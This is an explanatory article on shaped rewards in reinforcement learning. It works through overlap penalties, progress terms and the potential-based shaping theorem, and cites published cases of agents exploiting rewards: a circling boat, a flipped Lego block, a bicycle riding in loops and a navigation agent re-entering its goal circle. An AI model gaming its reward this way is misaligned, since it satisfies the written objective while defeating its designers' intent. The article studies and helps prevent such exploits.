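# Why shaped reward functions get exploited: overlap penalties, progress terms and other hand-written rewards

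## Shaped rewards and what it means to exploit them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward is the only description of the task that the agent gets, so what the agent learns depends heavily on how the reward is written.

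A cart on a track of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, can illustrate the basic terms. The cart starts on square 0 and should reach square 4. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are to move left or right (a move left from square 0 does nothing). A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always move right". An *episode* is one run from start to finish. The reward is 1 for reaching square 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the policy that always moves right gets its reward on the fourth move, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A policy that wastes two moves first has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The cart therefore learns to reach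 square 4 quickly, even though the reward has no term for time.

### Why designers add terms

A reward that arrives only on success is hard to get wrong, but it is also hard to learn from, because an untrained agent moves more or less at random. On the five-square track, a random cart needs 20 moves on average to reach the end, so it soon finds the reward. If the goal is 100 squares away, the average rises to 10,100 moves. If each episode also stops after 200 moves, the cart will almost never see a reward. Until it does, every policy it tries has a return of 0, so it has no basis for preferring one over another. Robots have the same problem in many more dimensions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that write reward code automatically, describes simple success flags in robotics as often too sparse for efficient learning without extra help.

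The usual help is to pay for steps along the way. The part of the reward that pays for the outcome itself is the *task reward*. Each hand-written addition is a *shaping term*, and the agent trains on the sum of everything, the *shaped reward*:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the $w$'s are weights that the designer picks. Most reward code has this form. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that when language models write and revise rewards, they too mostly produce weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

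A shaping term gives the agent additional ways to earn reward, so it can change which policy is best. Terms built from changes in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, provably do not change the best policy, but none of the shaping terms in the two examples below is of this kind.

### A room and a robot

The first example is a program that furnishes a room. It gets an empty rectangular room and a list of seven pieces of furniture, treats each piece as a rectangle seen from above, and places the pieces one at a time by choosing coordinates. It may stop whenever it likes. A plausible shaped reward, computed once when the program stops, is

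$$R_{\text{layout}} = T + 0.5\,P - 4\,O - 4\,B$$

- $T$ is the task reward: the share of the listed pieces that stand in the room with a clear path from the door, to pay for a furnished room that people can walk around in.
- $P$ measures, from 0 to 1, how close together the pairs on the list stand, to bring the chair to the desk.
- $O$ is the *overlap penalty*: it adds up, for each piece, the share of its area that lies on pieces already placed, to stop two objects from occupying the same floor.
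- $B$ adds up the share of each piece's area that lies outside the walls, to keep the furniture in the room.

The weights are invented, but the design is close to published ones. *OID-PPO* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that places furniture from the largest piece to the smallest. The state contains the shapes of the current and next pieces and a map of the occupied floor. The action is a pair of coordinates and one of four rotations. The reward is an unweighted average of six scores, each between −1 and 1, for pairing, access, facing away from walls, paths from the door, visual balance and alignment with the walls. A placement that overlaps another piece or leaves the room brings a penalty and ends the episode immediately.

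The second example is a simulated robot arm that must bring an object to a marked goal. At every time step it receives

$$R_{\text{robot}} = 10\,S - d(\text{object}, \text{goal}) - 0.5\,d(\text{hand}, \text{object}) - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

- $S$ is the task reward: 1 while the object rests at the goal and 0 otherwise, to pay for the delivery.
- The distance from object to goal is a *progress term*, there to make every centimetre in the right direction worth something.
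- The distance from hand to object is a second progress term, to get the arm to the object in the first place.
- The last term charges for the size of the action $a$, to discourage violent movements.

Without $S$, this reward and its three weights are the same as in *Pusher*, a practice task from the widely used open-source library Gymnasium. The agent sets a torque for each of the arm's seven joints, and an episode lasts 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. *Pusher* has no success term, so only the distance terms describe the task.

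### What counts as an exploit

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the objective as written but misses the outcome its designer intended, and collects around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which also raised that face. In another, an agent steering a boat in the racing game CoastRunners received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and did not finish the race.

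Both are *degenerate policies*, meaning they collect reward by a shortcut without performing the task. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a weaker learning algorithm may miss an intricate shortcut that a stronger one finds. A reward that has caused no trouble so far may therefore have been used only with weaker algorithms.

A definition with numbers in it is more useful than a collection of anecdotes, at least to somebody who has two versions of a policy and must decide whether training made things worse. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, write $R$ for the reward the agent trains on and $R^*$ for the intended one, which the agent never sees. For any reward $r$, let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average discounted return of policy $\pi$ when $r$ does the scoring. A change from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$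 is then reward hacking, or an *exploit*, if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

The trained return goes up and the intended one goes down.

In the furniture program, suppose π places all seven pieces within reach of the door, with the pairs close together ($P$ = 0.8) and the chair pushed halfway under the desk, as people do. Seen from above, half the chair overlaps the desk, so $O$ = 0.5 and the total is 1 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.6. If π′ places only the bed, it earns a seventh of the task reward, 0.14, and incurs no penalties. An agent that moves from π to π′ improves its score by 0.74 but leaves the room empty except for a bed. To stop a model from avoiding collisions by leaving furniture out, *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the collision score by a factor that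 shrinks when a layout has fewer than seven items.

Nobody can compute $J_{R^*}$ for a bedroom, or they would train on it. Designers instead use a *held-out metric*, a measure of success that played no part in the training reward. For a robot that must lift a cube and hold it up, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the example of counting successful two-second holds, while the training reward has separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. Researchers who plant the flaw themselves have an easier task, because they know what to exclude from the performance measure. Opryshko and colleagues took a simulated arm that should reach for a target and hid a button in its workspace, which gave a single bonus of 50 once the arm had spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region. They left the bonus out of the performance measure, so they could compare the return with and without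 it. With the standard learning algorithm, the arm went for the button.

This definition misses some exploits because it depends on where π starts. If a boat circles from the first hours of training and has never finished a race, its intended return has not fallen, so under a strict reading no exploit took place. Two older definitions avoid this problem in different ways. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proposed calling a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the training reward and the true reward rank in opposite order. This is a property of the rewards alone, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that it leaves open whether the policy that training produces is any good. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a comparison with a fixed reference policy. Their definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*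 (2025), first requires the training reward to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Hacking then means that the policy with the highest return on the training reward does worse on the true reward than the reference does. The circling boat does worse on the true reward than any reference policy that completes the course.

A *specification failure* is a fault in the reward as written, which ranks some unwanted behaviour above wanted behaviour whether or not an agent ever finds it. An *exploit* is such behaviour that an agent has found. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs wherever the training reward for a single action in a single state far exceeds the true reward. That seems too broad for shaped rewards, because shaping terms are meant to give reward where the task reward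 gives none, so many harmless ones would qualify.

### Three faults that look alike

When a robot arm twitches beside the object it should be pushing, an observer cannot tell why from the motion alone. The reward may be badly written, the simulator may be broken, or the policy may need more training.

A badly written reward favours the wrong behaviour however well the training goes. *HumanoidBench*, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, has one reward for walking and another for crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two simple hand-written policies earned as much as the best learned ones, by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. Because these two policies involve no learning, their high rewards can hardly be blamed on a learning algorithm.

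A reward can be sensible while the simulator's physics is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Change logs record more ordinary faults. In version 5 of *Pusher*, Gymnasium corrected the density of the object, which had been lighter than air, and fixed a bug that computed both distance terms from the positions before the physics step instead of after it. Neither fault could be found by reading the reward formula. Krakovna and colleagues count simulator bugs as specification gaming too, because the designer specified the task under a false assumption about the physics. That is reasonable, but the repair has to be made in the simulator, since rewriting the reward doesn't correct the physics.

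A policy that has not finished learning scores badly on both returns, and the reward already ranks better behaviour above what the agent is doing, so the agent needs more training or better exploration. A faulty reward and unfinished learning can also occur together, as the lone bed shows. The reward is faulty because it scores the bed above a full room with the chair tucked in. But the full room scores about 1.4, ten times what the bed gets, when the chair is clear of the desk, so an agent that settles on the bed has also stopped well short of the best score available. The usual way to separate the two problems is to score a known good behaviour under the same reward.

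Sometimes the task itself is impossible. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) tried to teach a simulated humanoid to stand on one leg by copying a hand-written sequence of poses. Seven changes to the reward, the starting state and the exploration all failed. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot.

### Continuous actions and exact edges

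In both examples the agent has a *continuous action space*, meaning that it chooses real numbers, such as a coordinate in metres or a torque, rather than moves from a short list. Yoon and colleagues note that earlier layout agents typically worked on grids, which limits where the furniture can go. A grid also limits how precisely an agent can exploit the reward. On a 10-centimetre grid aligned with the walls, a wardrobe is either inside the room or at least 10 centimetres through the wall. With real-valued coordinates, the agent can put it anywhere, including exactly at the limit of what the reward allows.

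The boundary rule of Lu and colleagues gives full marks as long as no piece of furniture has more than 1% of its area outside the room. A wardrobe two metres long can therefore stick two centimetres through the end wall without losing marks. If the agent gains anything from the extra space, such as a slightly better access score elsewhere, it has a reason to use the whole two centimetres and a strong reason to go no further.

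Bora's reward for walking on rough terrain had no term for the humanoid's waist joint, because the list of penalties came from a robot that turns at the hips. Bora found that the policy turned the waist to its mechanical limit of 45.00° and held it there on 100% of steps, with zero variance. The problem was not visible in the logs, where the twisted policy had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell about half as often.

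## Writing a progress term that cannot be collected repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to both balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalize driving away from it. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the roughly half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half, so every lap increased its total reward.

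A soccer-playing robot had the same trouble with a simpler term. The task was to score goals, but the shaping term rewarded the robot for getting the ball. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) reports that the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that well-known bugs in reward shaping come from terms that lack one particular mathematical form. A term with this form is only slightly harder to write than the bicycle's.

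### What each kind of payment is worth

For example, a robot starts on a straight line, 10 m from a goal that gives a reward of 10. At each step it moves 1 m in either direction or stands still. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot goes straight to the goal, it gets the reward on the tenth move, with a discounted value of 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1.

Suppose the progress term pays 1 for each metre of approach and nothing for retreat, like the bicycle's. Going straight collects about 9.6 for the ten metres, so the return is 18.7. Stepping in and out forever collects 1 on every second step:

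$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.3.$$

The designer could raise the goal reward until reaching the goal returns more than looping, but the reward needed depends on the discount factor. It is about 45 with γ = 0.99 and about 495 with γ = 0.999. Parr describes this kind of balancing as tricky in practice.

A second option is to reward closeness at every step, say with 1 minus a tenth of the remaining distance. Stepping toward and away from the goal near the start then earns little. But a robot that stops 1 m short of the goal earns 0.9 on every step from then on. Its return is 86.5, compared with 14.3 for finishing, so the best policy is to delay the end. Penalizing distance instead removes the reason to loiter, but it can give the agent a reason to end the episode early, depending on how the terms are weighted. Rewards at every step can also make an agent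 hurry. A care robot, described below with the other robot rewards, raced to its goal because it was rewarded for precision at every step.

The third option is to base the reward on the change in distance to the goal, so that the robot loses when it moves away what it gained when it moved closer. The table gives the return, including the goal reward, for three behaviours. The last row includes the discount factor in the difference, as described in the theorem below.

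| What the progress term pays on each step | Go straight to the goal | Step in and out forever | Stop 1 m short forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of approach, 0 for retreat | 18.7 | 50.3 | 8.6 |
| Closeness: 1 − distance/10 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 86.5 |
| Change in distance | 18.7 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Change in distance, discount included | 19.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

A learning agent does find the loop in the first row. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) recreated the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent received the task reward only at the goal, but a shaping term gave it 1 for every move right or down, toward the goal. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse with practice because it learned that it could go back and collect the same shaping rewards again.

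### The potential-function theorem

Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher for states that look more promising. On a step from $s$ to $s'$, pay

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ to any task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged for any function Φ, even one that guides the agent poorly or in the wrong direction.

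The proof that this form is sufficient takes a few lines. Follow the agent through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up the discounted shaping payments for the first $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it, so the intermediate terms cancel. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant and preserves the ranking of policies. In terms of the earlier definition of an exploit, a change of policy raises the shaped return only if it raises the task return by the same amount.

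When Φ is minus the distance, the constant is 10. The robot that goes straight and the robot that steps in and out both collect exactly 10 in shaping reward, so the goal reward of 9.1 determines which has the higher total.

Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from such shaping. This is exactly true only when γ = 1. In the example, a step in from 10 m earns 1.09 and the step back out earns −0.90, so a round trip earns a net 0.199 after discounting. The theorem still holds because these discounted gains never total more than 10, however long the robot keeps going, and a robot that goes straight in earns 10 in ten moves. A designer who tests a term on one short loop and gets a small positive total has therefore not necessarily found a bug.

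People often overstate the second half of the theorem. Ng and colleagues call the potential form *necessary* for preserving the best policies, in the sense that any other added term may produce worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. So for every term of another form, there is some environment and some task reward where the term changes the best policy, but these need not be the ones the designer is working with. For example, a designer who knows that the robot cannot turn round may be able to reward approach alone without changing the best policy.

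*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows that certain moves between states are impossible but nothing else about the dynamics. It proves that the potential form is still the only safe one, provided the agent might be able to choose between any two next states open to it. Ruling out a few moves is therefore usually not enough to make a term of another form safe, and such a term needs to be checked in the specific environment.

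The cancellation also depends on the code adding $F$ to the reward unaltered. Some training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, and clipping the negative values of $F$ to zero would turn the term back into the bicycle's reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical guarantee for a potential that stays fixed over time, and treats stored experience and reward normalisation as cases where one must check whether it still holds. If a designer edits Φ halfway through training, for example, stored values of $F$ computed under the old version no longer cancel against those computed under the new one.

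### Zero potential when the episode ends

When an episode stops after $T$ steps, no later step cancels the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, so it stays in the return. Because this term depends on where and when the agent stopped, it can change which policy is best. Defining $\Phi$ as zero in every state that ends the episode prevents this.

The value the code gives the potential Φ at the end of an episode can change which of two charging docks gives a robot the higher return. Dock A is 10 m to the robot's left and worth 10, dock B is 10 m to its right and worth 12, and reaching either one ends the episode. Without shaping, B is better, with a return of 11.0 against 9.1. Suppose the designer mistakenly sets Φ to minus the distance from A, which is −20 at dock B. If the code uses that value on the last step, the trip to B gets −8.1 in shaping and returns 2.9 in total, while the trip to A returns 19.1.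 If the code instead sets Φ to zero at both docks, each trip gets 10 in shaping and B is again better, by 21.0 to 19.1, even though Φ decreases as the robot approaches it.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) says that if training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state must also count as zero. This can go badly in practice. In the paper's experiments, an agent on a 25-by-25 grid lost 1 point for every step and had 250 steps to find the goal. To speed up learning, Müller and Kudenko lowered all the potentials by a constant, which was 20 in the simplest case. The jump from a large negative potential to zero at the cut-off then produced a large positive reward, wherever the agent was. In some runs, the agent kept going back to a square where an earlier episode had timed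 out. In each run, the agent either learned the task very quickly or did not learn it at all within 250,000 steps.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, since with enough exploration the agent would find the goal often enough to correct its estimates. But it is a good reason to keep potentials small near any state where an episode can end, and to check the reward given on the last step.

### Leaving out the discount factor

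Many designers write the simpler difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Parr mentions that people sometimes skip the discount. The effect is easy to work out, because the simpler difference equals the correct term plus a remainder:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets telescopes as before, so over an endless episode the shaping adds up to

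$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The remainder is a reward for closeness at every step, as in the second row of the table, but with its weight reduced to $1-\gamma$. At γ = 0.99 this is only a hundredth of Φ per step, but an agent that stays forever in a state with a potential of 9 receives it on every step, for a discounted total of 9.

Whether this matters depends on where Φ is highest. If Φ peaks at the goal and the goal state keeps its potential, the remainder favours getting there sooner, which is probably what the designer wants. Problems arise when Φ peaks elsewhere, or when a designer drops the discount but follows the rule that the potential is zero when the episode ends. Suppose Φ is 10 minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from 0 at the start to 9 at one metre from the goal, then drops to 0 when the episode ends. The last step then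 has a shaping reward of −9. If the reward for reaching the goal is 10, finishing is still slightly better than stopping short. If it is 8, the robot gets a higher return by stopping one metre short and staying there (8.6) than by finishing (7.7). If the designer restores γ to the difference, the robot that stops short gets a total shaping reward of zero, and finishing is better for any positive goal reward.

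### The agent that kept turning to face its goal

*OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) trained agents for image navigation with a progress term that already used differences, and the agents still exploited it. The agent starts at a random place in a simulated building, receives a photograph taken at the goal, and has to find the spot and stop within 1 m of it. It can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by 30°, or stop.

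Their starting point was a reward that Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman had published in 2022. It paid 5 for stopping within 1 m of the goal and another 5 for stopping while facing it to within 25°. It charged 0.01 per step and paid the change in distance to the goal. One more term was supposed to get the agent to look at the goal once it had arrived. With $d_t$ for the distance, $r_g$ for the 1 m radius and $\theta_t$ for the angle between the agent's heading and the goal, it was

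$$[d_t < r_g]\times(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_t),$$

where the bracket is 1 inside the radius and 0 outside.

The agent learned to enter the circle around the goal facing away from it, turn towards the goal to get the reward, leave, turn round outside, and come back in. It never ended the episode. Turning away inside the circle would have cancelled the reward for turning towards the goal, but turning away outside carried no penalty. Each half-turn gives a reward of up to π, about 3.1, so four of them give more than a perfect finish before discounting, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

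The angle term is a difference, so its gains and losses would normally cancel, but the condition in front of it prevents this. Any progress term that applies only in some states, such as near the goal or while the gripper is closed, has the same weakness. The agent can undo its progress without penalty where the term is switched off, then earn the reward again.

Yadav and colleagues repaired the term by moving the condition inside the potential. They defined

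$$\hat\theta_t = \begin{cases}\theta_t & \text{if } d_t < r_g\\ \pi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and paid $\hat\theta_{t-1}-\hat\theta_t$ everywhere. Outside the radius the agent now counts as facing directly away, whichever way it is looking. Entering can only gain reward, leaving can only lose it, and an agent that leaves gives back everything it earned by turning. The new term still has no discount factor in it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The remainder should do little harm here, because the potential is highest when the agent stands inside the radius looking straight at the goal, and that is also where stopping earns both bonuses.

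For a mid-sized network trained from scratch, the repair raised path efficiency from 27.9 to 33.5, while the success rate barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.9%. Path efficiency is the success rate reduced for detours, so before the repair the agents had been reaching the goal about as often but by longer routes. The repair helped a larger, pretrained network more, raising efficiency from 44.1 to 58.7 and success from 76.5% to 82.0%. These figures probably understate the damage, since Yadav and colleagues report each agent at its highest success rate on the validation buildings during training. Their training curves show that the larger agent discovered the loop after about 300 million steps, after which its training reward rose sharply while success and efficiency fell steeply.

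Yadav and colleagues suspect that nobody had reported this flaw before because it shows only in large enough experiments. The bigger loss with the bigger network fits that explanation, but it is only one comparison, and pretraining changed along with size. The agent didn't need fine control to exploit the term, since four discrete actions were enough.

### Learning speed is a separate question

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. Wiewiora's result explains how potential-based shaping affects learning during training. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose Q-values start out higher by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$. Given the same experiences, both learners make identical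 corrections to their tables, because the second learner's higher starting values add the same term, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, that the first learner receives in its reward. Since $\Phi(s)$ raises the values of all actions in a state equally, the usual rules for picking an action also give the same choices, so for such learners shaping is equivalent to starting with a guess about which states are good.

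A bad guess slows learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, reaching the goal even once may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least in environments without randomness.

Shaping can fail even when the potential is a good guess. Müller and Kudenko used the ideal potential for a 25-by-25 grid, the true best return from each square, so the combined reward was zero for every correct move and negative for every wrong one. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0.01, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, adding a constant to the potential determined whether the agent learned to solve the task reliably.

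They also show that small steps can earn payments of the wrong sign. When Φ is positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative payment if

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, in metres, the shaping reward is negative for any advance of less than about 9 cm. A robot arm that acts every 0.05 seconds and moves at one metre per second advances 5 cm per step, so it would receive a small penalty for every correct move near the goal. With negative potentials, small retreats earn a positive reward instead. The shaping rewards still add up correctly over the whole episode, but an agent early in training has little besides immediate rewards to learn from.

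Ideally, Φ is the best achievable return from each state, which in practice has to be estimated. Klassen describes two such estimates by Ng and colleagues. In the first, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per move, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The expected number of moves left is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that number. In the second, the agent has to collect numbered flags in order. The state records how many it has, and the potential rises with that number, so returning to a collected flag earns no further reward.

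The soccer robot could use the same idea, with Φ equal to 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise. It would get a reward of nearly 1 for gaining the ball and −1 for losing it, so vibrating against the ball would give a slightly negative total reward.

Potentials can also be learned from data. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, learn one from recordings of other agents, including agents with better sensors than the learner. Ordinary methods go wrong on such recordings because the recorded actions depend on things the learner cannot observe. The paper's method therefore estimates an upper bound on the best return from each state and uses it as Φ. In simulated control tasks with continuous actions, it consistently beat both unshaped training and shaping that ignored the hidden information. A badly estimated potential wastes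 training time but does not change which policy is best, so potential-based shaping suits this use well.

Automatically converting an arbitrary shaping reward into potential form has been less reliable. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second value function on the negative of the designer's shaping reward and used its changing estimates as the potential. On their grid, this turned the harmful rewards for moving right or down into helpful ones. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can still change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues proposed shrinking the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

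### A running humanoid

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid learning to run at commanded speeds, a harder test than a grid. The policy controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward was higher when the robot matched the commanded velocity and lower when its movements were jerky or forceful. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 m and symmetrical legs. Jeon and colleagues trained the robot ten times with the basic reward alone, ten times with the shaping terms added directly at every step, and ten times with the same terms turned into potentials. They scored every run on the basic reward to keep the comparison fair.

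The potential form learned only marginally faster, but its ten runs were much more alike, with a variance of 0.946 against 1.905 for the direct form and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. The two forms differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of one shaping term at a time by factors from 0.1 to 10. Changing the weights hardly affected the potential form. With the direct form and high weights, the policy optimized the shaping term at the expense of running. The term for keeping the body upright did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways. For someone tuning a reward, the potential form's tolerance of different weights is probably more useful than its slight gain in learning speed.

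Training was unstable with γ in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there and kept the learning algorithm's discount factor at 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. By the calculation above, they added the correct term plus a hundredth of the direct reward, which is small enough to be consistent with the insensitivity they measured.

With direct rewards, the robot ran with its body at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m that Jeon and colleagues had picked by hand. With potentials, the average was 0.639 m, the height that suited the basic reward. If 0.60 m is only a rough idea of how running looks, potentials are better because they leave the robot free to run at a different height. If the robot has to fit under a 0.62 m shelf, the height is part of the task, and a potential is the wrong tool because it cannot change how the task reward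 ranks policies. A potential would also be wrong for the penalty on violent movements in the robot arm's reward and for the overlap penalty in the furniture program, since both are meant to change which policy is best.

A potential also cannot repair a task reward that is wrong. The robot arm that flipped the red Lego block was exploiting the task reward itself. If a potential had guided the gripper towards the block, flipping would still have been just as good a policy, and the arm might have learned it sooner.

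## Writing an overlap penalty for a layout generator

Since an overlap penalty cannot be a potential, its formula alone has to rank good layouts above bad ones. Most formulas do this for two pieces of furniture of fixed size that must both stay in the room. But a layout generator can often leave a piece out, change its size or put it behind a wall, and these changes can lower the penalty without improving the room.

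### Measuring one overlap

For two pieces A and B, seen from above as rectangles, designers commonly use one of four measures:

- *Intersection area*, $|A\cap B|$, is the floor that both pieces occupy, in square metres.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU), $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$, runs from 0 for separate pieces to 1 for identical ones.
- *Overlap share*, $|A\cap B|/|A|$, is the part of one piece's own area that lies on the other. The furniture program's penalty uses this measure.
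- *Penetration depth* is the shortest distance that one piece must move to be clear of the other. If both rectangles are parallel to the walls, with sides $w$ and $h$ and centres $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ apart, it is

$$\min\left(\frac{w_A+w_B}{2}-|\Delta x|,\ \frac{h_A+h_B}{2}-|\Delta y|\right).$$

The table applies all four to a bed of 2 × 2 m and a table of 1 × 1 m.

| Position of the table | Area (m²) | IoU | Share of the table | Depth (m) |
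|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle of the bed | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Inside the bed, against its edge | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Half over the edge | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Beside the bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the middle, shrunk to 0.5 × 0.5 m | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.25 |

While the table lies wholly within the bed, the area they share is the table's full 1 m², so the area penalty is flat. A table in the middle of the bed can slide half a metre towards any side before the penalty changes. IoU and overlap share are flat in the same places because both are computed from the same intersection.

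The agent learns by trying slightly different placements and comparing their rewards. Suppose it aims to put the table in the middle of the bed and varies each coordinate at random with a standard deviation of 20 cm. More than 97% of its attempts then leave the table wholly inside the bed and get the same penalty, so comparing them gives no information about which way to move the table.

Penetration depth doesn't have this problem, since it falls by a centimetre for every centimetre the table moves towards the nearest edge. But it ignores the length of the overlap. A wardrobe that cuts 5 cm into the bed along a two-metre side has the same depth as one that cuts in 5 cm at a corner, though it takes up 40 times as much of the bed. The shortest way out can also lead through a wall. If the bed stands against the left wall and the table's left edge is 40 cm from that wall, the table must move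 1.4 m to clear the bed on the left and 1.6 m on the right. The depth penalty then rewards moving left, which puts the table outside the room. Adding a small depth term to an area penalty probably works better than using either alone, because the depth term gives the table a direction to move when it is inside the bed, while the area term still penalises the size of the overlap.

### How a generator can lower the penalty without fixing the layout

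An empty room has no overlaps, so a program can lower any of these overlap measures by leaving furniture out. In the furniture program, each piece that people can reach earns a seventh of the task reward, about 0.14, and the overlap penalty has a weight of 4. Ignoring the reward for pairs, the program scores higher by omitting the last piece if more than 3.6% of it would overlap other pieces wherever it was placed. A larger weight lowers this threshold, so raising the weight to prevent overlaps may cause the program to leave out more furniture.

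A program that chooses sizes as well as positions can lower some overlap penalties by shrinking objects. Halving the sides of the table in the middle of the bed cuts the area penalty from 1 to 0.25 and the IoU from 0.25 to 0.06, although the table is just as useless there as before. Overlap share stays at 1 because it divides by the table's own area, but the program can lower it by enlarging the table. A 3 × 3 m table that covers the entire bed has only 44% of its area on the bed. Dividing the overlap area by the smaller of the two objects' areas prevents both exploits.

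A layout generator can avoid an overlap penalty by placing a wardrobe on the far side of a wall, where it overlaps nothing in the room. Designers add a boundary term to prevent this, but the term has to penalize each piece separately. If it is a single pass-or-fail test for the whole room, then once one piece is outside, moving the others out adds no further penalty.

The remaining choice is how to combine the overlaps of all the pairs into one penalty. A sum penalizes every overlap. With an average, the generator can lower the penalty for a bad overlap by adding objects that don't overlap anything. A single overlap of 0.5 averages 0.17 across the three pairs in a room with three pieces, but 0.02 across the 21 pairs that exist once the generator has added four small objects in empty corners. If the penalty counts only the worst pair, and the bed and the desk overlap by 0.4, every other pair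 in the room can also overlap by up to 0.4 without changing the score. The generator also can't improve its score by separating other pairs until it has reduced the worst overlap.

### A constructed example: moving a table on and off a bed

Some layout programs start from a furnished room and rearrange it one move at a time. A designer might want to reward such a program for every overlap it removes. The following example is constructed, not taken from a published system. The reward for a move is

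$$\max(0,\ O_{\text{before}}-O_{\text{after}}),$$

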